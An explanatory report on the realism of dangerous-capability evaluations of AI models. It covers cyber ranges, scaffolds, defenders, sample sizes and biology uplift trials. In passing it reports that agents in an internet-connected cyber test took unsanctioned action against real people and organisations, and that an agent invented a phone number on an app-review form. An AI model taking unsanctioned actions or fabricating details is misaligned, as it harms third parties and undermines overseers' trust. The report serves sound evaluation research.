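# Dimensions of Realism in AI Dangerous-Capability Evaluations

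## What can be more or less realistic in a dangerous-capability evaluation?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a pathogen. Testers nearly always work in a simpler, safer setting than the one where the harm would happen. For example, they attack a small imitation network, or have volunteers write a laboratory protocol without growing any virus. Much of this is unavoidable. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that safe tests cannot perfectly copy classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that they should not, given recent containment failures. It is still unclear how much the simplifications matter.

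Dangerous-capability evaluations matter because people act on the results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections, and it restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities. A model reaches the Critical level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Hardened systems have fixed protections such as patches, strong passwords and restricted access. This definition specifies the conditions of the attack as well as the model's abilities, so someone has to argue that results from the conditions testers could arrange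 would also hold under those in the definition.

Companies such as OpenAI test their own models before release, and governments test them too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 leading systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It sometimes works with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their 2026 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Contractors also do some of the testing, and OpenAI brought one in for the tests in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

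### From question sets to live systems

The simplest format is a set of multiple-choice or open-ended questions, which a program or a second AI model usually grades. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government bodies), deals mostly with tests of this kind. A question set can show what a model knows about virology or network protocols, but not whether it can act on that knowledge.

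In a capture-the-flag task, the model connects to a vulnerable server where the designers have hidden a string of text called the flag. The model passes if its answer matches the flag. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, listed what these exercises tend to leave out. Most run only on Linux servers. The network is at best a handful of containers that can all reach one another, with few false leads and rarely any monitoring for an attacker to evade.

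Because of those gaps, AISI moved towards cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines. An attacker on a range has to explore, backtrack and carry what it learns from one machine to the next. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

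Human trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This result measures uplift in writing protocols, which is quite different from uplift in making viruses.

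Some testers use real systems. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite tests models on current off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted vulnerability. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used a live platform. They had an AI agent build a small iPhone app and take it through Apple's review, and Apple approved it. AISI has run cyber tests with access to the open internet. Its *Incident Report* describes how agents in one of these tests, in July 2026, took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

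Each format on this list combines several conditions, so ranking the formats by realism is not enough. AISI gave models five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each on its narrow cyber tasks (a token is a word or a piece of one), and up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. The two formats also differ in the network and the kind of task, and the maximum budget per attempt is forty times as large on The Last Ones. To find out how realism affects a score, one has to examine these conditions separately.

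### Five dimensions

An evaluator might want to know whether a model could steal the customer database of an invented furniture wholesaler with 300 staff. The evaluator must make at least five separate choices.

*Environment fidelity* is how closely the test's systems, materials and surroundings match those of the real situation. A minimal version of the wholesaler has three Linux containers on a flat network. A more realistic one has Windows machines, cloud email, a firewall between the office and the warehouse, and an outdated stock-control server. Hardening, such as patches and strong passwords, also counts as part of the environment because it does not react to an attacker.

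*Task distribution* is the mix of tasks in the test, which can resemble the real mix more or less closely. The evaluator could set a single exercise, such as a flawed web form with a planted path behind it (a route to the goal that the designers put there). A real intrusion is mostly other work: finding out what the wholesaler exposes to the internet, getting a first password, choosing which of forty leads to drop when some go nowhere, and finally carrying the data out.

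Evaluations differ in the *tools and time* they give the model for an attempt. A less realistic evaluation provides only a command line and a small token budget, which caps how much text the model can read and write. A more realistic one provides standard attack software, weeks to work, and a good scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and act over many steps.

*Threat-actor resources* are what the attacker brings besides the model, such as skill, money and existing access. In the simplest version there is no attacker, only an evaluator who types one line of instructions and gives no further help. A more realistic version might assume a criminal group of three that has bought an employee's stolen password and has one member who can steer the model when it gets stuck. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises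 the EU's code of practice as requiring signatories to draw out a model's abilities in a way that matches both the capabilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Threat-actor resources overlap with tools and time, because a group's money also limits the tokens it can buy.

The last choice is the *presence of defenders*, meaning whether a person or an AI agent watches the target and responds during the attack. In a simple test nobody responds, so the model can scan every machine without trying to avoid detection. In a more realistic test, the wholesaler pays a monitoring service, whose staff may notice the scan and disconnect the warehouse from the network.

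### A score with its conditions

With these choices in view, a capability estimate is best written as a conditional probability:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{model, environment, tasks, tools and time, actor, defence})$$

The bar means "given". A test yields the probability for one setting of the conditions to the right of the bar. The question about the wholesaler has the same form but different settings, so anyone who takes the test score as the answer assumes that the differences do not matter. Uplift is the difference between two such probabilities, one with the model and one without it, with the other conditions equal.

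An old result, from a model now long obsolete, still shows how much the scaffold can change a model's score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws in one class. Another team gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

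The tests of GPT-6 Astra show the same thing with a current model, though several conditions change at once. Irregular reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short, well-defined challenges at least once, averaged 59% on ten multi-stage attack scenarios, and solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) on real software and hardware. No single result measures the model's overall hacking ability. The results also depend on how success is defined, since the model solved nine of the ten attack scenarios at least once despite averaging 59% on them.

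The International Network therefore advises evaluators to record the model version, provider and all relevant settings with their results, and to document whether the model's safeguards were on. Safeguards fit most naturally under "model" in the formula. A test with refusals switched off estimates what the model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards. Evaluators can also measure the effect of these conditions directly. The US Department of Energy describes a tool called Stormbreaker that lets users change one or more components, such as the prompt, the tools or the environment, in a controlled experiment.

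### Two senses of "realistic"

So far "realistic" has meant "resembling the real situation". People also use the word for a test whose results predict what happens in the real situation, and a test can have one of these properties without the other. Psychologists have separate names for them. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments* (Horan, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a review of tests for people with schizophrenia, uses *verisimilitude* for how far a test's demands resemble those of everyday life, and *veridicality* for how far its scores are empirically related to everyday functioning. Verisimilitude is a matter of judgement, whereas veridicality is usually measured as a correlation.

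One classic test in that field has patients match abstract symbols to numbers against the clock. Hardly any daily task resembles this, yet scores on such traditional tests correlate weakly with real-world functioning, at around 0.2 to 0.3 (a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variance). A more lifelike test from the 1990s uses props and has patients call directory assistance on a landline and pay a bill with a paper check. In places where people no longer do either, these tasks don't resemble most patients' daily lives. Horan and colleagues warn that more verisimilitude does not guarantee more veridicality.

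The same can happen with the wholesaler if the evaluator builds a detailed replica, including the stock-control server and the staff calendars, but leaves the administrator's password in a text file on the first machine to make sure the range is solvable. The replica looks like the company, but the score mainly reflects whether the model opens text files. Now suppose another evaluator takes a hundred recent flaws in common office software and puts each in its own bare container. This test doesn't look like any company, but it would be the better one for the purpose if models' scores on it rose and fell with their success in authorised break-ins at real firms. Nobody could tell which test was better just by looking at them. Because evaluators cannot stage the worst outcomes to see which scores predicted them, they often have to judge a test by how closely it resembles the real setting.

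An evaluation's realism depends on the setting it is meant to represent. In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) criticise psychologists for calling for "real-world" experiments without saying which part of the world they mean. They revive an older recommendation that researchers state which conditions they want to generalise to and how the experiment represents them. A laboratory room is a poor place to study how children behave at home, but a good place to study how they behave somewhere strange. Similarly, a cyber range without defenders is unrealistic for a bank but quite realistic for a wholesaler that has never paid for monitoring. The International Network separates tests meant to predict a real-world outcome from tests of an abstract concept. Resemblance to a particular setting matters much less for the second kind, so somebody who only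 wants to compare two models' skill at cryptography may lose little by using a bare container.

### Errors in both directions

Artificial tests often overstate what a model can do. In mid-2026 AISI wrote that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent lost nothing by being noticed. When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, it switched off the browser's content sandbox, which confines the code on a web page. The exploit the model found would therefore need a further flaw to take over a browser in its ordinary configuration. Kapoor and colleagues add that a task specified precisely enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for, so a model can do well on the test without acquiring the wider ability.

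Other simplifications make the task harder than it would be in reality. Budgets are the clearest example. AISI capped one set of cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI expected that without the cap, success rates would rise too high for it to estimate the length of task a model can complete, which is its usual measure.

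Evaluations also differ in how they handle incidental obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues mention agents that fail because they meet a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Real websites have CAPTCHAs, but a criminal watching the screen would solve one in seconds and let the agent carry on. An evaluation that includes the CAPTCHA but leaves out the human attacker therefore produces an estimate that is too low. Adding realism along one dimension can make an estimate worse if another dimension is still simplified.

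One result from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has errors of both kinds. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the range's research domain in every completed run, with no planted path to follow. Some conditions helped the models. No security team responded, a Windows protection for stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Other conditions may have held them back, because AISI thought that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guide could each have improved the results. Some features could have had either effect. For example, the network had no legacy clutter, which in a real company includes both dead ends that slow attackers and forgotten machines with weak passwords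 that help them.

AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is sound as a claim about what the models can do on this network. Barnett and Thiergart argue more generally that a success proves the ability exists, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not draw it out. But a floor measured under one set of conditions does not establish a floor under others. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. These two limits could bias the result in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect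 the errors to cancel.

### Another list of five

Kapoor and colleagues classify capability evaluations by five dimensions, which only partly overlap with the five above. Two of theirs clearly concern realism. *Openness* is whether the test takes place among live users, services or platforms instead of in a sandbox, which is the same as environment fidelity. *Complexity and duration* is whether the task has many interdependent steps and would take a person days or weeks. It belongs to task distribution and also affects how much time a model needs.

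Two other dimensions concern how a test is run and scored. The *number of tasks* does not affect how realistic each task is, although a single task can hardly represent a mix of tasks. The *method of evaluation* is whether the testers read the agent's logs closely or rely on one aggregate score. This affects what they learn, but not what the agent faced. In the App Store test, the testers could see from the logs that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, which they could not have learned from a pass-or-fail result.

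*Human intervention* belongs partly to each of the two groups. Kapoor and colleagues intend it as a rule for running the test that lets people step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. In a test of misuse, the same rule also changes the assumed attacker, because a criminal who solves the CAPTCHA for the agent is taking part in the attack.

The authors treat no single dimension as decisive. For instance, they count Anthropic's project of having agents write a C compiler as an open-world evaluation even though it ran in a sandbox, so "open-world" does not mean the same thing as "realistic". Their list does not include the attacker's resources or the presence of defenders as separate dimensions. It covers capability tests in general, and in most of those, such as building a phone app, nobody is trying to stop the agent.

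## How can one tell whether a dimension changes the estimate?

The cleanest way is to change only that dimension. For the furniture wholesaler, an evaluator could build the network once and fix the model version, prompt, scaffold, token budget and definition of success. The evaluator would then run the attack many times, each time from the same copy of the machines, with a security team watching half of the runs, and compare the probability of success with and without the team.

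Repetition matters because a model's output is partly random, so the same attack may succeed on one run and fail on the next. It also helps to alternate between undefended and defended runs. If all the undefended runs took place in March and all the defended ones in April, a change to the model's servers in between could look like an effect of the defenders.

The answer holds only for the conditions that stayed fixed. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, compare this with a wind tunnel, where engineers test two wings under the same airflow and the measurements hold only for that airflow. A relevant difference that the evaluator neither fixed nor deliberately varied is a confound, because nobody can separate its effect from the one under study. Some confounds come from outside the test. For example, search results change from day to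 day, so two runs with live web access may pose different problems even if the evaluator changed nothing.

### Why published comparisons rarely isolate one dimension

Evaluators usually build a new test because strong models have begun to pass the old one, and seldom to study realism. The new test is usually harder and more realistic in several ways at once, which makes it hard to separate their effects. AISI's move from narrow cyber tasks to The Last Ones is one example. *ARENA* (2026), a proposal for testing AI cyber defenders, describes the same problem. It proposes naming five parts of every test (the attack, the environment, what the agent can observe, the agent and the rules) and varying only the environment and the observations that come with it.

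Two runs on the same network can differ in more than the dimension being tested. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran one range with and without an AI defender, but the attacker worked for about 48 hours over five sessions in the undefended version and for under seven hours in the defended one.

Even careful experiments can vary more than the dimension they are testing. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with each of three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, with three attempts at each question. Starace preregistered a plan to give every scaffold the same tools, but one scaffold kept a web browser while the other two had web search. The largest gap between scaffolds for a single model was 28 percentage points. It was between the scaffold with the browser and the others, so the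 difference in tools may account for some of it. The 28-point figure also excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found a subtler confound in tests of traits such as bias and truthfulness, rather than dangerous capabilities. Six models answered questions directly and through three scaffolds. One scaffold split each question into parts for separate copies of the model, and measured safety fell by an average of 7.3 points. But the splitting usually removed the multiple-choice options, and Gringras showed in a separate experiment that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changes scores by about 5 to 20 points. Much of the scaffold's apparent effect may therefore come from the question format. Making an evaluation more realistic can introduce similar confounds.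 For example, to add defenders to the wholesaler's network, an evaluator has to install monitoring servers, which give the attacker new machines to break into.

### Level, ranking and threshold effects

A change in realism can matter in three ways. A *level effect* changes the score itself. A *ranking effect* changes the order of the models. A *threshold effect* moves a model across a decision line, such as the score above which a company restricts access.

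Suppose, with invented numbers, that models A and B score 80% and 60% on a simple test and that the line is at 50%. A more realistic version could turn out in any of these ways:

| Realistic scores | Level effect | Ranking effect | Threshold effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 70%, B 55% | yes | no | no |
| A 65%, B 45% | yes | no | yes, for B |
| A 60%, B 70% | yes | yes | no |

A small change in a model's score can reverse a decision. If the threshold is 50%, a fall from 51% to 49% would do so, though it would hardly show on a chart. The average over several models can also stay about the same while individual models' scores change a lot. In Gringras's experiment, two of the three scaffolds changed average safety by less than two points. Under the third, on identical questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

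The order of the models survives if a change shifts them all equally. It is at risk when some gain or lose more than others. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, work this out for scaffolds. With $T$ tasks and $S$ scaffolds, the reliability of a benchmark's ranking of models is

$$\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{task}}}{T} + \dfrac{V_{\text{scaffold}}}{S} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{TS}}$$

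Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, $V_{\text{task}}$ is the variance that arises because different tasks are easy for different models, $V_{\text{scaffold}}$ is the variance that arises because different scaffolds suit different models, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variance. A scaffold that helps every model equally adds nothing to the formula. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but does not change $V_{\text{scaffold}}/S$. If $V_{\text{scaffold}}$ is as large as $V_{\text{model}}$ and the test uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed $1/(1+\tfrac{1}{2})$, or about 0.67, with any number of tasks. The same reasoning applies to the other dimensions. For example, results from a thousand tasks on undefended networks do not show whether the models would rank the same way on defended ones.

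Rankings often carry over to new conditions better than scores do. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) finds that models that do well on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, tend to do well on other image benchmarks, but their error rates don't carry over. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used small sets of tasks to predict how agents would do on eight full benchmarks. For agents on scaffolds that weren't used to fit the predictions, the best method explained 65% of the variation in scores, down from 90%, but about 90% of pairs of agents were still ranked in the right order.

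Ndzomga ranked complete agents, each a model together with its scaffold. Hardy and colleagues estimated that rankings of complete agents have a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but that rankings of the underlying models are less reliable, at 0.15 to 0.84 depending on the benchmark.

Some apparent effects on rankings are noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of three models under four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o tied with one rival under one scaffold, tied with the other under a second and came last under a third. But each model tried each task only once per scaffold, so one lucky success could raise its score by almost seven percentage points. Larger tests can also leave rankings uncertain. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models on a large multiple-choice test and found that three of the eight gaps between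 neighbours were not statistically significant.

Stable rankings provide limited reassurance for dangerous capabilities, because decisions usually depend on how capable a model is in absolute terms. A company that must decide whether its model can break into hardened systems learns little from knowing that the model ranks second at that task.

### How many runs it takes

In another invented example, a model robs the wholesaler in 60% of runs without defenders and in 20% with them. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 without defenders and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 with them. The odds ratio is 1.5/0.25 = 6, so the defenders cut the odds to a sixth.

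The evaluator does not know these percentages and has to estimate them from runs. A common standard asks for 80% power, meaning that the experiment detects a real difference of this size four times in five, and 5% significance, meaning that it reports a difference one time in twenty when there is none. With a normal approximation, the number of runs per condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.8)}{(0.6 - 0.2)^2} \approx 20$$

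The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Smaller effects need far more runs. If the defenders cut success only from 60% to 40%, the same formula gives about 95 runs per condition. If they cut it only to 50%, the formula gives about 385.

With ten runs per condition, the evaluator would have only about an even chance of detecting even the large effect. Suppose the attack succeeds in six of ten runs without defenders and in three of ten with them. A suitable error bar for such small samples is the Wilson interval. For an observed success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its ends are

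$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives roughly 31% to 83% for six successes and 11% to 60% for three. Combining them gives an interval for the difference that runs from a success rate about 12 points higher on the defended version to one 60 points higher on the undefended version, so the defenders may have stopped most attacks or had no effect.

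The more familiar error bar, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is too narrow for samples like these. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a model passes every run, this interval shrinks to zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. The Wilson interval for ten successes in ten runs is 72% to 100%. Many of the most realistic tests provide only a single run, and the Wilson interval for one success in one run is 21% to 100%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests cannot cleanly rank models, since the same agent may vary more from run to run than two agents differ from each other.

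If the comparison uses many tasks instead of many runs of one task, the evaluator can gain precision by giving the model every task under both conditions and analysing the differences task by task. This largely cancels out variation in task difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for comparing two models, and in one of his examples it removes a third of the variance. Even so, he calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions, and no evaluator has that many cyber ranges. Twenty runs per condition on one range are more feasible, but they measure the effect of defenders on that range, and the effect could differ on another network.

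### Ceilings, floors and interactions

A dimension can seem not to matter because the test is too easy or too hard to show its effect. With the odds ratio of 6, a model that succeeds in 99% of undefended runs still succeeds in 94% of defended runs. If run ten times with defenders, it would more likely than not succeed every time, and an evaluator would need over 200 runs per condition to detect the drop reliably. Equally effective defenders would lower a 3% success rate to 0.5%, which is just as hard to detect.

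Ceilings are a practical problem because many tests are now saturated, meaning that the best models nearly always pass them. GPT-6 Astra took over the research domain of AISI's Zero Energy range in every completed run, so a bigger budget could not have raised its success rate there. Ndzomga recommends tasks with success rates between 30% and 70%. The information gained about ability from a task is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success, and is highest when $p$ is 50%. On a saturated range, an evaluator can use other measures, such as the time or number of tokens the attack took.

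Dimensions can also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the setting of another. In this invented example, the entries are success rates:

| | Small token budget | Large token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Easy target | 95% | 97% |
| Hard target | 10% | 45% |

The larger budget adds 2 points on the easy target and 35 on the hard one. Someone who varied the budget only on the easy target would conclude that budgets hardly matter, even if they held everything else constant. The ceiling explains only part of the difference, since the larger budget multiplies the odds of success by 1.7 on the easy target and by 7.4 on the hard one.

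Starace's results include a case like this. With the spoiled runs left out, the best and worst scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 were 3 points apart on the easier questions and 28 apart on the harder ones. The pattern did not hold for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, where the gap with all runs counted was 23 points on the easier questions and 20 on the harder ones.

An evaluator has to vary dimensions together systematically to find interactions. Five dimensions with two settings each make 32 combinations, which at 20 runs each require 640 runs per model. Changing one dimension at a time from a common starting point needs only 120 runs, but it misses every interaction. As a compromise, an evaluator who suspects that one pair interacts, such as budget and hardness, can test all four combinations of those two and leave the rest fixed. Statistical models also help. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox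 with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, shows how to split the variation in scores among its sources and estimate the difficulty of each item.

### When added realism pays

Even a real level effect may not be worth measuring if it would not change a decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to establish which decision depends on a test before they build it. Suppose a company restricts any model that scores above 50%, and suspects that defenders would cut the odds of success to a sixth. Adding defenders would not change the decision for a model at 95%, which would fall to 76%, but it would for a model at 60%, which would fall to 20%.

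This suggests a simple rule. Added realism pays if

$$\text{chance that it changes the decision} \times \text{loss from a wrong decision} > \text{extra cost}$$

The rule assumes that any change to the decision corrects it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a more realistic test costs an extra \$300,000, a wrong decision would cost \$20 million, and the decision based on the simple test has a 10% chance of being wrong. A perfect test would be worth 10% of \$20 million, or \$2 million, and no real test can be worth more. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) uses this value of perfect information as an upper bound on what a company should pay for a trial of an AI product, and then values the specific experiment separately. If the realistic test would catch half of the wrong decisions, it has a 5% chance of changing the decision and is worth \$1 million, well above its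 cost. If it would catch only a tenth of them, it is worth \$200,000, which is less than it costs.

Realistic tests can also introduce errors, for instance when a complicated range breaks down and a capable model appears to fail. If the test in the example had a 1% chance of turning a right decision into an equally costly wrong one, its value would drop from \$1 million to \$800,000.

The extra cost is the easiest of the three quantities to know. The chance of changing the decision is harder, but the evaluator can estimate it roughly from how close the score is to the threshold and from earlier comparisons on similar tests. The loss is the hardest. A company can estimate the cost of needlessly delaying a model's release, but there is little experience to draw on for the cost of a pathogen or a failed power grid. To justify its cost, the \$300,000 test needs a 6% chance of correcting the decision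 if the loss is \$5 million, but only a 0.006% chance if the loss is \$5 billion. Even without knowing the loss, an evaluator with a fixed budget can use the rule to choose between two upgrades that bear on the same decision, because the loss is the same for both. The better upgrade is the one with the higher chance of correcting the decision per dollar.

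## Does testing in a physical laboratory change the estimate for biology?

Most biology evaluations take place on a screen, where a model answers questions about laboratory work or a person writes a plan with the model's help. Making a pathogen also requires physical work, so moving a test into a laboratory greatly increases its environment fidelity. Two trials published in February 2026 give some idea of how much this matters. Both compared novices who had AI models from around mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet. The novices with AI did far better on screen, but in the laboratory the researchers found no significant difference on the main measure.

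### Novices at a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English, film and psychology, and these ten worked through six sets of questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single coding or design task, either with or without AI. Time limits ran from an hour and a half for many questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

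Participants with AI could choose among several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and could check one model's answer against another's. Those without AI could search the web but had to avoid the AI summaries in search results.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised novices' adjusted accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. It is close to the odds ratio of 4.7 that CSIS cites for AI's effect on success at protocol writing.

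The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Novices with AI scored 0.277, and novices without AI scored 0.051. Experts without AI scored 0.222, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The comparison with experts is therefore weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups of novices.

On most of the question sets, the best model scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On a test of basic molecular biology techniques, for example, the model alone scored 0.492 and novices with AI scored 0.253. So the novices left much of the available help unused, even on tasks that consisted only of questions.

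The exception to the general gain was a long virology design exercise, where novices scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper on which the exercise was based. They suspect this removed the need for a literature search, where AI might have helped most. They also left a required section out of the instructions, but did so for both groups of novices, so the omission mainly affects comparisons with the models. Only about 15 people did the exercise, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

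The overall estimate also has a weakness, because ten people answered nearly all the questions outside the coding and design tasks, usually with two people per question. Hundreds of answers from ten people are weaker evidence about novices in general than the same number from hundreds of people would be.

### Novices at a bench

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their five tasks stood in for stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used materials that could not cause an outbreak. They received goals but no instructions, and could not ask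 other people for help. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues fixed in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three. The Wilson intervals for the success rates are about 2% to 13% with AI and 3% to 14% without.

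| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

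Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, where the group with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on this task was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). But Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so one significant result is only modest evidence.

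The trial also measured how far people got. Four of the tasks were divided into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps put the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Another model, which pooled all five tasks after the trial, estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

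Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

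### Is there really a gap?

The bench trial's main result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, so it does not show that AI had no effect. The range is this wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the rate observed in the internet-only group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

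Low power explains why the laboratory result was not significant, but not the whole difference between the trials. If AI had multiplied the odds of completion by 4.16, the on-screen odds ratio, about 23% of the AI group would have finished, and the laboratory trial would have had a better than 80% chance of detecting the effect. At a baseline accuracy of 5%, the on-screen interval converts to a ratio of rates between about 2.4 and 5.3, which barely overlaps the laboratory interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If both intervals are sound, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty.

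Part of the gap comes from measuring it as a ratio of success rates. Over half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, so even a perfect assistant could have multiplied that rate by no more than 1.8. On screen, the novices started from 5%, so their rate could have risen by a factor of up to 20. Odds ratios avoid this ceiling, but the odds ratio for growing cells is only about 1.8, and those for the other tasks are lower.

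### Models, time and misuse of the tools

Neither the choice of models nor safeguards can explain much of the difference between the results. Both trials used leading models of the same generation, and the bench group even received GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place, but about 90% of their AI users gave no sign of trouble getting past them. The bench group also had far more time, up to 156 hours.

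A more plausible explanation is that novices used the models badly. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. However, the interval on that finding runs from a moderate disadvantage to nearly triple the odds of success, so it is only weak evidence about whether better use would have helped.

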